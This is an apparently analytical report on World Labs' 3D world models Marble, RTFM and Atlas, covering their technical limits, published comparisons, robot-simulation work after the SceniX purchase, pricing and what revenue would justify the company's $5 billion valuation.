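| High-quality mesh | About 600,000 triangles with textures, or 1 million with coloured corners; 100–200 MB | Software that can't use splats |

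Splats are semitransparent blobs with no solid surface, so a physics program has no clear boundary for detecting when a ball hits the floor. Developers therefore put an invisible collider mesh in the same place as the splats, and the program tests the ball against the mesh. One demonstration in World Labs' *Interactive world examples* uses this method in a tavern where players can throw objects that bounce off the furniture.

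The collider is coarse to save computing time, since a physics program may check for collisions hundreds of times a second. A simple shape can stop a game character from walking through a table. It is less useful for a robot learning to pick up a cup, because a simplified mesh may fill in the gap between the cup and its handle, where a gripper's finger would have to go.

The high-quality mesh takes up to an hour to make and still looks worse than the splats. World Labs warns of holes, uneven surfaces and floating fragments, especially around thin objects, glass, mirrors, the sky, and places that the input didn't show well. Splats can imitate a reflection by changing colour with the viewing angle, but the mesh program has to locate the surface, which is hard with a mirror because it looks like an opening into another room.

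Size is uncertain too, because a photograph alone doesn't show whether a kitchen is real or part of a doll's house. The programming interface exports splats in arbitrary units, and World Labs supplies a factor for converting them into metres. World Labs' *Release notes* say that since January 2026 the exported worlds have been "roughly scaled" to match real units. That is accurate enough to put a human character in a room at a plausible size, but not to order furniture from the measurements.

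### What version 1.1 changed

World Labs released two new Marble models in early April 2026, about six weeks after the February round. The release notes date them to 2 April, and the company's public announcement, which Li (2026) shared, followed on 7 April. The announcement said, without giving measurements, that Marble 1.1 improved lighting and contrast and brought "a major reduction in visual artifacts".

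Marble 1.1 Plus makes larger worlds. Radiance Fields' *World Labs Releases Marble 1.1 and Marble 1.1 Plus* explains that earlier models worked within a fixed amount of space, so a street had to fit into roughly the same volume as a living room. The new model automatically adds as many as five blocks of space, which World Labs calls "dynamic cubes", if the scene needs them. World Labs' *Choosing a model* doesn't give the size of a cube. Users can't apply the expansion tool to a world made with 1.1 Plus, so they have to choose between automatic expansion and directing it themselves.

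### How Marble performs in tests

Most published comparisons of Marble come from teams that were building competing systems, and their criticisms are similar. For *WorldGen* (2025), researchers gave Marble one central view of a medieval village they had generated with their own system. Marble's version looked good from the starting point but lost quality within three to five metres. For *HY-World 2.0*, Tencent's researchers gave Marble 1.0 and their own system the same panoramas, and reported that Marble's worlds were severely blurred and missing geometry when the viewpoint changed a lot. They ran this test on 30 March 2026, three days before version 1.1 appeared in the release notes.

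Two papers published after the update report much the same problem. *ABot-3DWorld 0* (2026) compared Marble with its own model on indoor, street, scenic and aerial scenes. It found that Marble produced high picture quality in individual views, but left blind spots where the input showed little, blurred fine structures, and distorted shapes away from the original viewpoint. *WorldClaw* (2026), another Tencent paper, again used a medieval village. Marble did well within a small area, but distant parts were incomplete or distorted, and individual splats became visible close up. Version 1.1 therefore seems to have left the problem partly unsolved, unless these teams tested the older model.

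Competitors have a reason to pick scenes that suit their own systems, and these comparisons rely mainly on a few selected pictures. The medieval villages are an especially hard test for a product that World Labs described in September 2025 as making "room-sized worlds". Even so, four papers found that quality drops with distance, and World Labs itself advises users who want to expand a world to look for blurry areas at its edges. Quality probably drops because a visitor who moves away from the centre of the panorama sees more and more surfaces that the panorama never showed.

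*WorldAct* (2026) had 20 people score images from six Marble worlds on a scale from one to five, without knowing which method had produced them. The complete scenes averaged 4.20 for naturalness. Individual objects cut out of the same scenes averaged only 2.58 for the completeness of their surfaces; a sofa that looks convincing in its room, for example, can have no back.

*WorldAct* then generated new versions of the objects, which raised the completeness score to 3.93, but naturalness fell to 3.78 when it reassembled the scenes. An AI model, GPT-5.5, rated 50 pairs of objects and 50 pairs of scenes. Its scores were lower throughout but changed in the same directions. Six scenes are too few to establish how good Marble is in general, and the researchers had an interest in finding a defect that their method could repair. But the 1.6-point gap between scenes and objects is large, and one would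 expect it from a system that starts with a panorama.

Other researchers have used Marble as a source of training data. *FlyMirage* (2026) generates Marble worlds and records simulated drone flights through them. Marble doesn't label the objects in its worlds, so the system uses a separate program, Boxer, to find each object and draw a box around it. The system first moves a virtual camera around the centre of the world, in a circle only ten centimetres in radius. Boxer is less accurate for distant objects, so the system then explores the scene to get better views of them. The project shows that Marble can save researchers from building hundreds of environments by hand, at least when a drone only has to fly past objects.

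Mohapatra's warehouse test is the closest to an independent check on a real place. Mohapatra gave World Labs' model 20 frames from three areas of the food bank, with the presenters masked out by hand. The model estimated the camera's position for every frame and distances in metres. From these, Mohapatra built a scene of about 747,000 splats for 20 cents. The lowest rack beam in the aisle came out about 1.9 metres above the floor, which is plausible, but nobody measured the building to check.

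The picture was less impressive. The model's version of the aisle was a set of sparse fragments, while ordinary splats trained on 72 frames looked like photographs from positions near the camera's path. This is partly because the model received only eight frames of the aisle. Mohapatra also asked the model twice to generate views of parts the video hadn't shown, but both requests failed on World Labs' servers without an explanation, so the test didn't measure how well the model fills in missing areas. The functions Mohapatra used differ from those in the guide to Marble 1.1, so this was probably a newer model than the one investors could try in January.

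### Moving objects and physical properties

Marble's worlds are static. In a world made from a picture of a harbour, the boats don't rock and the flags don't move, because each splat has one fixed position. The program can add smoke, flames and flowing water when it exports a video, but this movement exists only in the video.

Marble is particularly weak with people and animals. World Labs' *Creating worlds from images* advises against using pictures of them because the model doesn't support them well. It also advises against close-ups and flat graphics such as logos. World Labs' *FAQ* tells users who want characters to add them in other software after exporting the world. This is normal practice in games, where different artists make the scenery and the characters. The limitation matters more for the kind of understanding Li illustrated with the cat and the glass, since Marble can produce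 the table and the glass but can't show the glass being pushed or falling.

The glass would also be stuck to the table. *WorldClaw* notes that Marble outputs a whole scene without separate objects that a user can control. The physics program treats the collider mesh as a single shape. The mesh doesn't record the weight of the glass, the slipperiness of the floor or the hinges on the cupboard door. A developer who wants a robot to open the cupboard has to cut the door out of the scene, rebuild the parts that were hidden, and add the hinge, weights and friction by hand or with another program.

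On this evidence, Marble fits World Labs' own description of a simulator for the shape of a room-sized scene, within the limits of its rough scale, but hardly at all for how things in the room behave. In its launch post, already public in January, World Labs called Marble "just a step" and named interaction, for people and AI agents, as the next opportunity. An investor who valued World Labs for its use in robotics was therefore paying for models that the company had not yet released. Atlas, the first of these models to replace Marble as the company's main model, will also power future versions of Marble, according to Radiance Fields' *World Labs Announces New World Model, Atlas*.

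## Later models that predict new views and simulate robots

Marble builds a scene once and stores it as splats, which ordinary graphics software then draws. World Labs has also built models that can work without a stored 3D scene. Each time the viewer moves, a neural network generates the new picture directly from earlier ones. The company showed the first of these models, RTFM, in October 2025 and a much more capable one, Atlas, in September 2026. Between those dates, it bought SceniX, a company that trains and tests robots in simulation.

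### RTFM, the real-time preview

RTFM stands for Real-Time Frame Model. It starts from one or more pictures of a real or invented place and treats each as the view from a known camera position and direction, together called a pose. When the viewer moves, the model generates what a camera would see from the new pose:

new picture = model(earlier pictures with their poses, new pose)

World Labs' *RTFM* (2025) describes a diffusion model, also called RTFM, that the company trained on a large collection of videos to predict each frame from the frames before it. The model has no hand-written rules for light. It learned to produce reflections and shadows from the videos, whereas traditional graphics programs need people to design the shapes, materials and lighting. World Labs argued that traditional methods "do not trivially scale to more data and compute", and that simple methods that do scale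 tend to win in AI.

Memory is the hard part for a model of this kind, because its only record of a world is its pictures of it. If a viewer leaves a room and comes back, the model has to use old frames to make the room look the same, and every second of exploration adds more of them. World Labs estimated that a 4K video at 60 frames a second would require over 100,000 tokens (the small units in which the network processes a picture) every second. An hour at that rate comes to over 360 million tokens, and processing all of them for every new frame would take far too much computation.

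RTFM instead stores each frame with its pose and retrieves only nearby frames to generate a new view. World Labs calls this "context juggling". For example, ten minutes of exploring at 30 frames a second produces 18,000 frames. If the model uses only 20 of them, generating the next frame takes about as much computation as generating one in the first few seconds.

World Labs promised that the world "will never be forgotten", and keeping the frames prevents one kind of forgetting. But generated views of the same spot can still be inconsistent, as they can in other systems, because the model uses different frames when a viewer reaches the spot by another route. World Labs published no measurement of how often this happens.

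RTFM ran at interactive speed on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, though World Labs gave no exact frame rate. That is modest hardware for a model of this kind, but RTFM needs the chip for as long as someone is exploring, whereas a visitor's own phone can draw splats. RTFM's worlds were static, and World Labs listed movement and interaction as future extensions. Anyone could try the demonstration in a browser, so investors in January 2026 could judge both this approach and Marble's.

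### What goes into Atlas and what comes out

World Labs trained Atlas from scratch to handle text, pictures, camera poses and depth maps, which record how far what each pixel shows is from the camera. Atlas treats a video as a series of pictures. From these inputs, it can generate ordinary pictures, 360-degree panoramas, depth maps, and up to a minute of video at 1440p, a resolution between high definition and 4K.

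The same network does all of this because it treats every task as a sequence. Like a chatbot adding words to a text, it adds one element at a time, and each depends on what came before. According to World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), tasks differ in what the sequence contains. In outline:

| Task | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Move a camera through a photograph | The photograph and a series of new poses | A picture for each pose |
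| Find the shape of a room | Pictures of the room with their poses | Depth maps |
| Make a panorama | A written description | A 360-degree picture |
| Circle a frozen moment | Videos from several phones, with new poses | Pictures from places where no phone stood |

Atlas generates each picture with a form of diffusion called rectified flow, which mixes pictures and noise in a straight line during training:

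noisy picture = (1 − t) × original + t × noise

The number t runs from 0 to 1. The network learns to estimate the difference between the noise and the original, which gives the direction from one to the other. To make a picture, the program follows that direction back in steps. Straight paths help because a few large steps along a curve would take the program further off course. World Labs says changing the number of steps lets Atlas trade quality for speed.

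Depth maps turn the pictures into something a program can measure. The focal length of a camera, expressed in pixels, links a position in the picture to a position in space:

sideways distance = depth × pixels from the centre ÷ focal length

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a table corner at a depth of 2 metres that appears 300 pixels right of the image's centre is 0.6 metres to the camera's right. Repeating this calculation for every pixel, and accounting for each camera's pose, produces a point cloud, a large set of points in 3D space. Atlas then fills the gaps and turns the points into splats, the format Marble uses.

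This step is optional for film-makers who only need video, because Atlas's network generates the video directly, without splats or a mesh. Game developers and robotics engineers usually need the 3D output.

### Rebuilding real places

Marble can be relied on to reproduce only "elements of" a real place. Atlas is designed to copy a place accurately when given enough pictures, and it invents whatever they leave out. World Labs demonstrated this with an aerial view of a garden. From one photograph taken on the ground, Atlas reproduced the garden and invented its surroundings. A second photograph added the real cottage next door, but the main house was still invented. With a third, the whole view matched the real place. In a larger test, the company used two to 25 photographs of Stanford University's Main Quad to generate flights high above the campus.

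World Labs says two or three pictures are typically enough for a faithful result and that Atlas can use more than a hundred. The garden example makes clear that "faithful" can only apply to what the pictures show. The launch post doesn't describe any way of marking which parts Atlas invented.

The company also measured accuracy. It gave Atlas and five open-source reconstruction models the same pictures and poses from seven public collections, and had each model predict the 3D position of every pixel. Atlas's average error was 2.53% of the true distance, or about 2.5 centimetres at one metre, against 2.87% for the best competitor.

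Atlas had the lowest error on six of the seven collections, but some leads were tiny. On KITTI, a collection of street scenes recorded from a car, it scored 6.00% and the next best model 6.02%. Its clearest lead was on the indoor collection NRGBD, with 0.65% against 1.05%. The exception was Tanks and Temples, which includes large outdoor scenes, where one competitor scored 4.02% and Atlas 4.24%.

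World Labs ran all the models itself, which kept the conditions equal but means the test wasn't independent. Atlas's result is impressive because it also makes videos, while the other models were built only for reconstruction. Still, Atlas is not a precise measuring instrument. A robot gripping a test tube may have only a few millimetres to spare, so it would need closer cameras or additional sensors to get measurements more accurate than Atlas's average error.

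### The camera-control comparison

Someone using a typical video generator describes the camera movement in words, such as "pan right, then rise", and the model determines how far and how fast the camera moves. With Atlas, the user can set the camera's exact position and angle, and can also place pictures at chosen points in space. In one demonstration, World Labs put two unrelated pictures some distance apart, and Atlas generated doorways and hallways to connect them.

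World Labs tested how well models follow camera instructions by giving Atlas and five video generators a single picture and a sequence of one to three camera movements. Outside raters compared Atlas's video with one competitor's and chose the one that followed the intended path better.

| Competitor | Votes for Atlas |
|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 | 75% |
| Gemini Omni Flash | 81% |
| Happy Horse 1.1 | 86% |
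| FLUX 3 | 93% |
| Seedance 2.5 | 94% |

These margins are large, and World Labs says they grew as the paths became more complex. It does not say how many raters took part or how many videos they compared, so readers cannot calculate the margin of error.

The main difficulty is that Atlas received the path as exact camera poses, while the other models received a description in words. A model could follow the instruction "pan right" and still turn 30 degrees when the test called for 60. World Labs acknowledges that better prompts might have helped some competitors, but says it used text because that is the most common way to describe camera movements to these models.

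This is a reasonable way to compare products. *WorldExam* (2026), a benchmark for video world models, also converts each intended movement into the format a model normally accepts, whether a camera path, a series of key presses or a sentence. WRBench, another benchmark, does much the same. But both are designed to include models that accept exact camera paths, and World Labs' test had no such competitor. The result is useful to a film-maker choosing between these six products, but it tells researchers little about whether Atlas understands space better than another model with the same kind of camera input.

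The raters also judged only whether the camera went the right way, so a model could win while changing the shape of a chair or replacing a window with a door. WRBench first checks whether a video brings an object back into view after the camera has turned away, and only then assesses whether the object has stayed the same. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, the paper that introduced WRBench, was published in June 2026, before Atlas came out, and reports results for 23 models. Atlas ties each picture to a place in space, which should help it keep objects consistent, but World Labs' preference test doesn't measure whether it does.

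### From early access to Frameboy

World Labs first offered Atlas to selected partners on 1 September and asked others to request access. On 5 November it introduced Frameboy, which World Labs' *Research & Insights* describes as "Atlas in Real-time" and a way to explore worlds interactively. Frameboy therefore returns to the idea behind RTFM with the newer model. To make it fast enough, World Labs probably used some of the methods that Atlas can use according to the September post, such as taking fewer diffusion steps, reusing calculations, and training a faster model to imitate a slower one.

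The general release followed on 12 November, with tools for the public and an interface for developers. One of the tools, Viewfinder, rebuilds a scene from one or more overlapping photographs. Users can then steer a virtual camera through the scene and export still pictures, video clips or splats, according to *World Labs Atlas for 3D world creation* (Foroudian, 2026). Atlas also has a version of Chisel, the layout tool from Marble.

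Whether Atlas is a simulator depends on the definition. World Labs called it a "world simulator" in the launch post, and Huxiu (虎嗅网) agreed because Atlas's output is measurable. On launch day, however, co-founder Justin Johnson, posting on Hacker News as jcjohns (2026), defined simulators as models that predict how the world responds to actions, and placed Atlas "somewhere between renderer and simulator".

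Johnson's answer fits the published design better. Atlas accepts a camera pose, so it can predict what a robot will see after rolling two metres forward. Its listed inputs do not include the force of a gripper or the movement of an arm. A camera pose may be enough for robots that only navigate. World Labs filmed two large spaces with a phone, gave Atlas 24 frames of each, and had simulated robots follow different paths through them. Atlas generated the colour and depth images that the robots' cameras would have recorded. For robots that handle objects, World Labs makes a weaker claim in its launch post, that Atlas "aids in building" a simulation.

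### SceniX and how robots learn in simulation

World Labs gained most of its expertise in handling objects by buying SceniX. SceniX's three technical co-founders included Yunzhu Li, an assistant professor at Columbia University who had been a postdoctoral researcher under Fei-Fei Li at Stanford. Another was a Columbia professor specialising in simulation, who had worked at the visual effects company Weta Digital. The deal began when SceniX signed up as a customer of World Labs' Marble after the product's launch, Fei-Fei Li recalled in an interview transcribed in TMTPost's *World Labs收购SceniX后，李飞飞与李昀烛揭秘具身智能终局*. She phoned Yunzhu Li to ask about the account and only then learned that the company was his.

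Fei-Fei Li said World Labs and SceniX had complementary skills, since SceniX had expertise in robots and physics simulation but lacked generative models and computer vision. Yunzhu Li said that rebuilding real environments was still too expensive and that World Labs could make it cheaper by working from a few pictures.

A robot's control program, which researchers call a policy, is usually a neural network that turns camera pictures into movements. Training one on a real robot is slow, because someone has to put the objects back after each attempt and repair whatever breaks. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026), published a week after the purchase, describes SceniX's alternative, which works roughly as follows:

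1. Engineers record the robot, its sensors, the surroundings, the objects and demonstrations of the task.
2. They rebuild all of this as a simulation, including how objects move, bend and touch.
3. They run the same fixed series of movements on the real and simulated robots, and compare what the cameras see, how the objects move and how the attempt ends.
4. They create thousands of variations with different lighting, clutter, object positions and physical properties.
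5. The control program practises in these variations, and the engineers then run it on the real robot.

The fixed movements in the third step are a demanding check on the simulation because the robot can't correct for errors as it moves. An error in the simulated friction changes where the box ends up. A control program that uses visual feedback might correct for a box that has slid too far, which would hide the error.

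The variations in the fourth step help with properties that the engineers cannot measure. World Labs acknowledges that an object's weight and friction may be uncertain, and that cables and packaging bend in ways that simple models miss. A program trained on both slippery and sticky cables depends less on a correct estimate for the cable it is handling. The simulation can also provide exact data on forces and contacts that a real robot may not be able to sense.

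World Labs reported five tasks in which a robot worked for an hour without human help:

- routing a power cord around a refrigerator;
- threading, plugging in and unplugging cables;
- moving test tubes;
- picking single markers out of a pile;
- picking single pencils out of a pile.

World Labs also showed a two-armed robot packing boxes, including under altered lighting. The company said all these control programs were trained without real-world data, although the simulations were based on recordings of the real tasks.

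Cables are difficult to simulate, so this is good evidence that the method can work on more than simple blocks. It is weaker evidence of reliability. World Labs does not say how many attempts fitted into an hour, and the number matters. After a run with no failures, a common rule gives an approximate upper limit for the true failure rate, with 95% confidence:

highest plausible failure rate = 3 ÷ number of attempts

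In its introduction, World Labs describes robots operating reliably "for hours", but each timed run it lists lasted one hour. If a robot made one attempt a minute for an hour without failing, its failure rate could still be as high as 5%, which would mean about 24 failures in an eight-hour shift.

### How well simulated success predicts real success

Robotics teams can also use simulation for testing. A team may save dozens of versions of a control program during training and need to know which is best. World Labs argues that a simulation need not reproduce real success rates exactly if it ranks the versions correctly. Suppose three versions succeed in 90%, 70% and 40% of simulated attempts, but only 75%, 50% and 20% of real ones. The team would still choose the best version, even though the simulation overstates all three success rates.

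Huxiu likens this to the Wright brothers' wind tunnel, which helped them find the better wing shapes before they built a full-size aircraft. The comparison works for choosing a design, but a warehouse owner deciding whether to buy the robot needs the real figure of 75% and would still have to test the robot on the warehouse floor.

For its published test, World Labs used a two-armed robot that picks up a cube with one arm and passes it to the other. Each version of the control program made 2,000 simulated attempts and 100 real ones. In each set, the cube started inside the area used in training for half the attempts and outside it for the other half. World Labs reports that versions that did better in simulation also did better on the real robot, and that the regions of success and failure were similar in simulation and reality. In one paired example, the robot gripped the cube close to its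 edge and nearly dropped it in both the simulated and the real attempt.

The report's text gives no correlation coefficient, the usual single measure of how closely two sets of results agree. The number of attempts does show how fine a difference the test could detect. The standard error, a measure of how much a success rate varies by chance, is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the true success rate and n is the number of attempts. At a success rate of 80%, the standard error is 0.9 percentage points for 2,000 simulated attempts and 4 points for 100 real ones. If one version had a true success rate of 80% and another 85%, the better one would fail to score higher in about one in five comparisons of 100 real attempts each.

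The test can confirm that the simulation separates good versions from bad ones, but not that it ranks nearly equal versions correctly, because the real results are too noisy to establish their order. For many teams, rejecting the bad versions would save a lot of robot time. The larger gap in the evidence is that the test covers only one task. A cube is rigid and easy to model, so a simulation that ranks programs correctly for cubes might do worse with the cables in World Labs' other demonstrations.

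### Whether robots can learn from video models

Many robotics companies instead use models that predict video. Given a picture of a table and a proposed movement, the model generates what should happen next. Nobody has to estimate the weight of a cup or the friction of a cable, and the model can learn from the enormous supply of existing video.

In the interview that TMTPost transcribed, Yunzhu Li objected that robots need a simulated world that stays consistent over time and from every angle, and that responds properly when the robot touches it. If a robot pushes an object and the object vanishes, which he called a common fault of existing video models, the robot gets no useful feedback. The fault could also teach the robot the wrong behavior, because a training program rewards whatever works in the simulation. If the task is to clear a table and pushing an object makes it disappear, the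 robot may learn to make objects disappear.

A leaderboard from *World-in-World*, which tests video models by having them help an AI agent complete tasks, supports part of this objection. With the video model Wan2.1, which scored 0.478 for picture quality, the agent succeeded in 58.3% of tasks. After further training, the model's quality score fell to 0.380, but the agent's success rate rose to 62.6%. Picture quality is evidently a poor guide to usefulness. But the figures also suggest that extra training can make a video model more useful without adding a separate physics program. The leaderboard dates from September 2025, so it is weak evidence of how good the newest models are.

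When World Labs introduced RTFM, it argued that learned methods improve more readily with data and computing power than hand-designed 3D methods do. If that is true for images, it may also be true for physics, and a video model trained on enough examples of robots touching things could learn not to make objects vanish. Conventional simulations also have errors, as SceniX's trouble with friction and flexible cables shows, but these are usually easier to find because an engineer can inspect the friction value and change it.

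Yunzhu Li conceded that video models are getting stronger, and he does not want to rely on physics alone. He plans to start with a simulation that has a lot of structure built in, train robots in it, and feed the data they record in real workplaces back into the model, which would then be partly physical and partly learned. This seems the safer choice for now for tasks that involve contact, since World Labs has shown control programs transferring from such simulations to real robots. It has not published a comparison with a program trained in a video model on the same tasks, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

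One model could eventually combine the two approaches. Yunzhu Li described a network that takes in pictures, text, depth and actions. Given a picture and an action, it would predict what happens next, serving as a simulator. Given a picture and a goal, it would choose the action, serving as the robot's control program. Fei-Fei Li said World Labs did not rule out building a model that outputs actions. Atlas already handles pictures, text and depth, but the version World Labs described in September neither took in nor produced actions.

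## Customers, prices and revenue

At the time of the January report, World Labs was selling subscriptions to the Marble web app and charging software companies for each world they generated through its new programming interface. Atlas became generally available in November.

### Prices

SiliconANGLE (2025) listed the monthly prices when Marble launched. World Labs' *Subscriptions & billing* gives the same prices for the Standard and Pro plans and explains what each plan permits.

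| Plan | Price a month | Worlds a month | Price per world | What it offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 4 | $0 | Worlds from text, one picture or a panorama |
| Standard | $20 | 12 | $1.67 | Adds video, multiple pictures, 3D layouts, editing and exports |
| Pro | $35 | 25 | $1.40 | Adds commercial rights, expansion and high-quality meshes |
| Max | $95 | 75 | $1.27 | Adds volume |

Commercial rights start with the Pro plan, so a studio that wants to sell work made with Marble has to pay at least $35 a month. Pro's 25 worlds a month is a maximum, because editing and expanding a world also use credits. A basic world from one picture takes 1,580 credits. In World Labs' example of more advanced work, a user makes a world from several pictures, edits it twice and expands it once, which takes 3,900 credits. A Pro subscriber who always worked this way would get about ten worlds a month.

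Companies that use the programming interface buy credits separately, at 1,250 for a dollar. According to World Labs' *Pricing*, making a panorama from text or an ordinary picture takes 80 credits, and turning it into a world takes 1,500:

cost of one world = (80 + 1,500) ÷ 1,250 = $1.264

A rough draft of a world costs about 18 cents. Exporting a high-quality mesh costs another $2.80, more than twice the price of the world itself. Splat exports are free.

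Marble 1.1 Plus, the version for larger worlds, costs up to $1.20 extra per world, depending on size. Worlds made with it up to 25 June 2026 cost an average of $1.71. The median for every type of input was the basic price, so at least half of the worlds needed no extra space. For every type except text, at least a quarter of the worlds cost the maximum. World Labs does not publish how many worlds these averages cover, so they cannot be used to estimate the model's revenue.

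Atlas also uses credits. *李飞飞最新世界模型正式开放，我用它一句话造出重庆山城* (凤凰网, 2026), a hands-on review first published on the Chinese technology site ifanr, lists 50 credits for one picture and 5,000 for a complete splat scene. New users receive 10,000 credits, enough for two such scenes.

The review does not give a credit's price in dollars. Foroudian cites other sources for a price of $5 per splat scene and warns that World Labs has not confirmed it. The figure is plausible because it would make 1,000 credits worth a dollar, the same rate as Marble's Standard plan. An Atlas scene would then cost about three times as much as a basic Marble world.

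ifanr's reviewer asked for an alley in the hilly city of Chongqing on a stormy night, with a train passing through a building. An AI agent spent about 30 minutes building the rough shapes, and corrected a bridge pier that was hanging 8.25 metres above the ground. Atlas then drew the alley from 12 camera positions for 160 credits, or 16 cents at the unconfirmed rate. The agent's own work costs extra, at 10,000 credits for every million tokens it writes.

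### Who uses the models

Many of the users World Labs has named are film-makers. *Marble Labs*, the company's list of case studies, says that Promise turned archive pictures into 3D environments for *Harlan Coben's Final Twist*. Joshua Kerr combined Marble with tools from Lightcraft and Beeble to revive his first zombie film. World Labs' *Announcing the World API* (2026) names two more companies that have built Marble into their products. Escape.ai turns existing films into spaces viewers can explore, and Preview lets directors look for camera angles inside a scene made from one picture.

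In games, a small team called WithLore took two months to build ICARE, a dream world that runs in a web browser. Rosebud AI combined Marble with its own game-making tools to let users create and share multiplayer 3D spaces.

Several architecture and design companies use the programming interface. Fenestra turns sketches into spaces that designers and clients can walk through together, xFigura adds Marble's worlds to software for professional designers, and Interior AI serves consumers. SHoP Architects told World Labs that the technology "will drastically reduce the communication gap" between designers and clients.

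In robotics, Lightwheel worked with World Labs on testing robots in many generated environments instead of a few carefully reconstructed ones. Another case study describes how to bring Marble's worlds into Isaac Sim, Nvidia's robot simulator. In medicine, researchers at the Champalimaud Foundation and King's College London make environments for individual patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who confront their fears in them as part of therapy.

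Neither the January announcement nor the summaries in the list of case studies includes a measured saving in time or money. SHoP's statement is a prediction. WithLore's two months is an actual duration, but the summary includes no estimate of how long the project would have taken without Marble. A useful test would have similar teams build the same scene with and without Marble, and count the hours spent repairing holes in the meshes.

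World Labs selected these examples itself, and they do not show how many users pay. It called the companies in its January announcement "early partners" and described its work with Lightwheel as a research collaboration. Some of the companies named, including Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz, are also investors. World Labs' *Bringing Marble to Life*, a case study about the product's launch video, quotes a member of Andreessen Horowitz's media team. The examples are reasonable evidence that Marble has uses in several industries, but weak evidence that customers with no ties to World Labs will pay full price.

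### Revenue and the $5 billion valuation

World Labs' revenue and number of paying customers are not publicly known. The company mentioned neither when it announced its sale to AMD, and SiliconANGLE's account of the January talks includes neither. The figures may never be published, because US rules generally require a listed company to publish the accounts of a business it buys only if the purchase is large relative to the buyer, with a threshold of 20% on measures such as price and assets. At $8.2 billion, the purchase was almost certainly too small to reach that threshold for AMD.

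It is still possible to work out how much revenue would have justified the January figure. Investors often compare companies by their revenue multiple:

revenue multiple = valuation ÷ yearly revenue

They accept a higher multiple when they expect revenue to grow quickly. At a multiple of 20, a $5 billion valuation requires $250 million a year. World Labs could reach that sum with any one of the following:

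| Product | Price | Sales needed for $250 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Standard subscriptions | $240 a year | 1.04 million subscribers |
| Pro subscriptions | $420 a year | 595,000 subscribers |
| Max subscriptions | $1,140 a year | 219,000 subscribers |
| Worlds through the programming interface | $1.264 each | 198 million worlds |

Marble would have had to gain more than 8,000 Pro subscribers a day in the ten weeks after its launch to reach 595,000 by the day of the January report. The multiple of 20 is only an example, but even at 100 times revenue, World Labs would have needed $50 million a year, or about 119,000 Pro subscribers.

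If World Labs had, as a guess, 20,000 Pro subscribers in January, they would have brought in $8.4 million a year. At 20 times revenue, the subscription business would be worth $168 million, or about 3% of the $5 billion valuation. Even 100,000 subscribers would account for only 17%. Most of the valuation therefore probably depended on future growth and on models that World Labs had not yet released.

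Large contracts are the main uncertainty in this estimate. World Labs offers custom plans for big organisations but does not publish the prices. Annual revenue would reach $250 million with only 250 customers paying $1 million a year each. World Labs did not mention any contract of that kind in its January announcement, though companies often keep such terms private.

### The case for much higher revenue

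Supporters of World Labs point to how much companies already spend on 3D work. Contrary Research estimates that a big-budget title costs more than $300 million and that studios spend 30–40% of their budgets on labour-intensive 3D modelling and design. That comes to at least $90 million. If Marble cut that spending by a tenth, a studio would save at least $9 million per title, about 8,000 times the yearly price of a Max subscription. World Labs could then charge large studios much more.

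The tenth is only an illustration, and current exports may need too much repair for a big-budget game. Contrary Research also says a single set of synthetic 3D data for training robots can cost over $100,000. It cites a forecast that demand for 3D generation will grow by 24% a year from 2025 to 2032, which would make it about 4.5 times as large.

AMD made a similar argument when it announced its investment in March, saying it expected World Labs to speed up creative work first and later provide simulations in which robots could learn. Autodesk had also invested. Its chief executive, Andrew Anagnost, said that combining World Labs' models with Autodesk's expertise would lead to new ways of working in design and simulation, according to Technology Magazine's *Marble Worlds*.

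AMD and Autodesk both had an interest in praising a business they partly owned. They could also profit even if few people subscribed to Marble, since AMD sells the chips World Labs uses and Autodesk could put the models into its own software. Their investments are therefore better evidence that they valued the technology than that they expected World Labs to earn high revenue.

### Doubts about the market

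Few people make 3D scenes for a living, so 595,000 Pro subscribers would be a lot for a specialist tool. World Labs argues that easier tools will bring in new users. It says its programming interface lets companies add 3D spaces to their products without a 3D production team, and according to the review republished by 凤凰网, people with no modelling skills should benefit too. The therapy project is one use outside the existing market. But occasional users may try the free plan and leave, and World Labs has not published figures on how many stay.

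Video generators are another threat, since many customers only want a finished clip. Radiance Fields' *World Labs Formally Launches Marble, A Generative World Model* reports that Marble's scenes stay the same as the user moves through them, and that users can export them to other software. These features matter to a director who needs six shots of the same room, but much less to someone making a ten-second advertisement. World Labs can also compete for customers who only want a clip, because Atlas can output video.

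Other 3D companies compete for these customers. Hang Chu of Viggle publicly compared Viggle's JST-2 model with Atlas and criticised the extra steps and time Atlas needs to turn generated views into splats. Chu has a product to promote, but the delay is real. Creating a full splat scene takes about 15 minutes, according to the review in 凤凰网.

Exploring Atlas in real time avoids that wait but could be expensive. World Labs' *Frameboy* (2026) says that the system needs a powerful cloud server and is "not cheap compared to local rendering methods". Foroudian repeats an unconfirmed price of $0.50 a minute. At that price, 20 hours of play a month would cost $600, while exported splats can run on the player's own device. World Labs expects better hardware and software to lower the cost. Until then, live generation probably suits planning a film shoot better than running a game.

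Many artists object to generative AI because they fear losing their jobs and because developers have trained models on their work without permission. The fear of job losses applies directly to the business case, since much of the modelling budget that World Labs could help studios save is artists' pay. World Labs co-founder Justin Johnson told TechCrunch at Marble's launch that it was meant to supply material for game studios' existing process, not to replace the whole of it. The review in 凤凰网 gives this some support, noting that people still have to design the interaction, program the characters, and check and adjust the exported scenes.

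Kerr and WithLore also show how small teams can attempt projects they might not otherwise have afforded, in which case nobody loses work. It is harder to argue that nobody loses work when a large studio buys Marble to cut its modelling costs. If large studios refused to use Marble because their artists opposed it or they worried about copyright, World Labs would lose the customers who could save the most money.

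## Rival kinds of world model and what investors paid for them

An investor considering World Labs in January had other ways to invest in machines that understand physical space. Google, Nvidia and several startups were working towards similar abilities by different methods. The $5 billion valuation was therefore at risk even if World Labs had the right goal, because a company using another method could beat it.

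### Genie generates the next frame

Google DeepMind's Genie produces a world as video, one frame at a time. A user starts with a sentence or a picture, steers with ordinary controls, and can type instructions while the world is running, such as a request for rain. Each new frame depends on what the model has already shown and what the user has just done:

next frame = model(earlier frames, user's latest action)

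TechTalks' *Why generative world models aren’t ready for real-world applications* (2025) describes this design in Genie 3, the previous version, which ran at 24 frames a second without an explicit 3D model. A Genie researcher explains in Google's *Ask a Techspert* that no game engine runs in the background either. If the user bumps into a ball, the network has to predict that the ball will roll. World Labs' RTFM also generated new frames from earlier ones, but only the camera could move.

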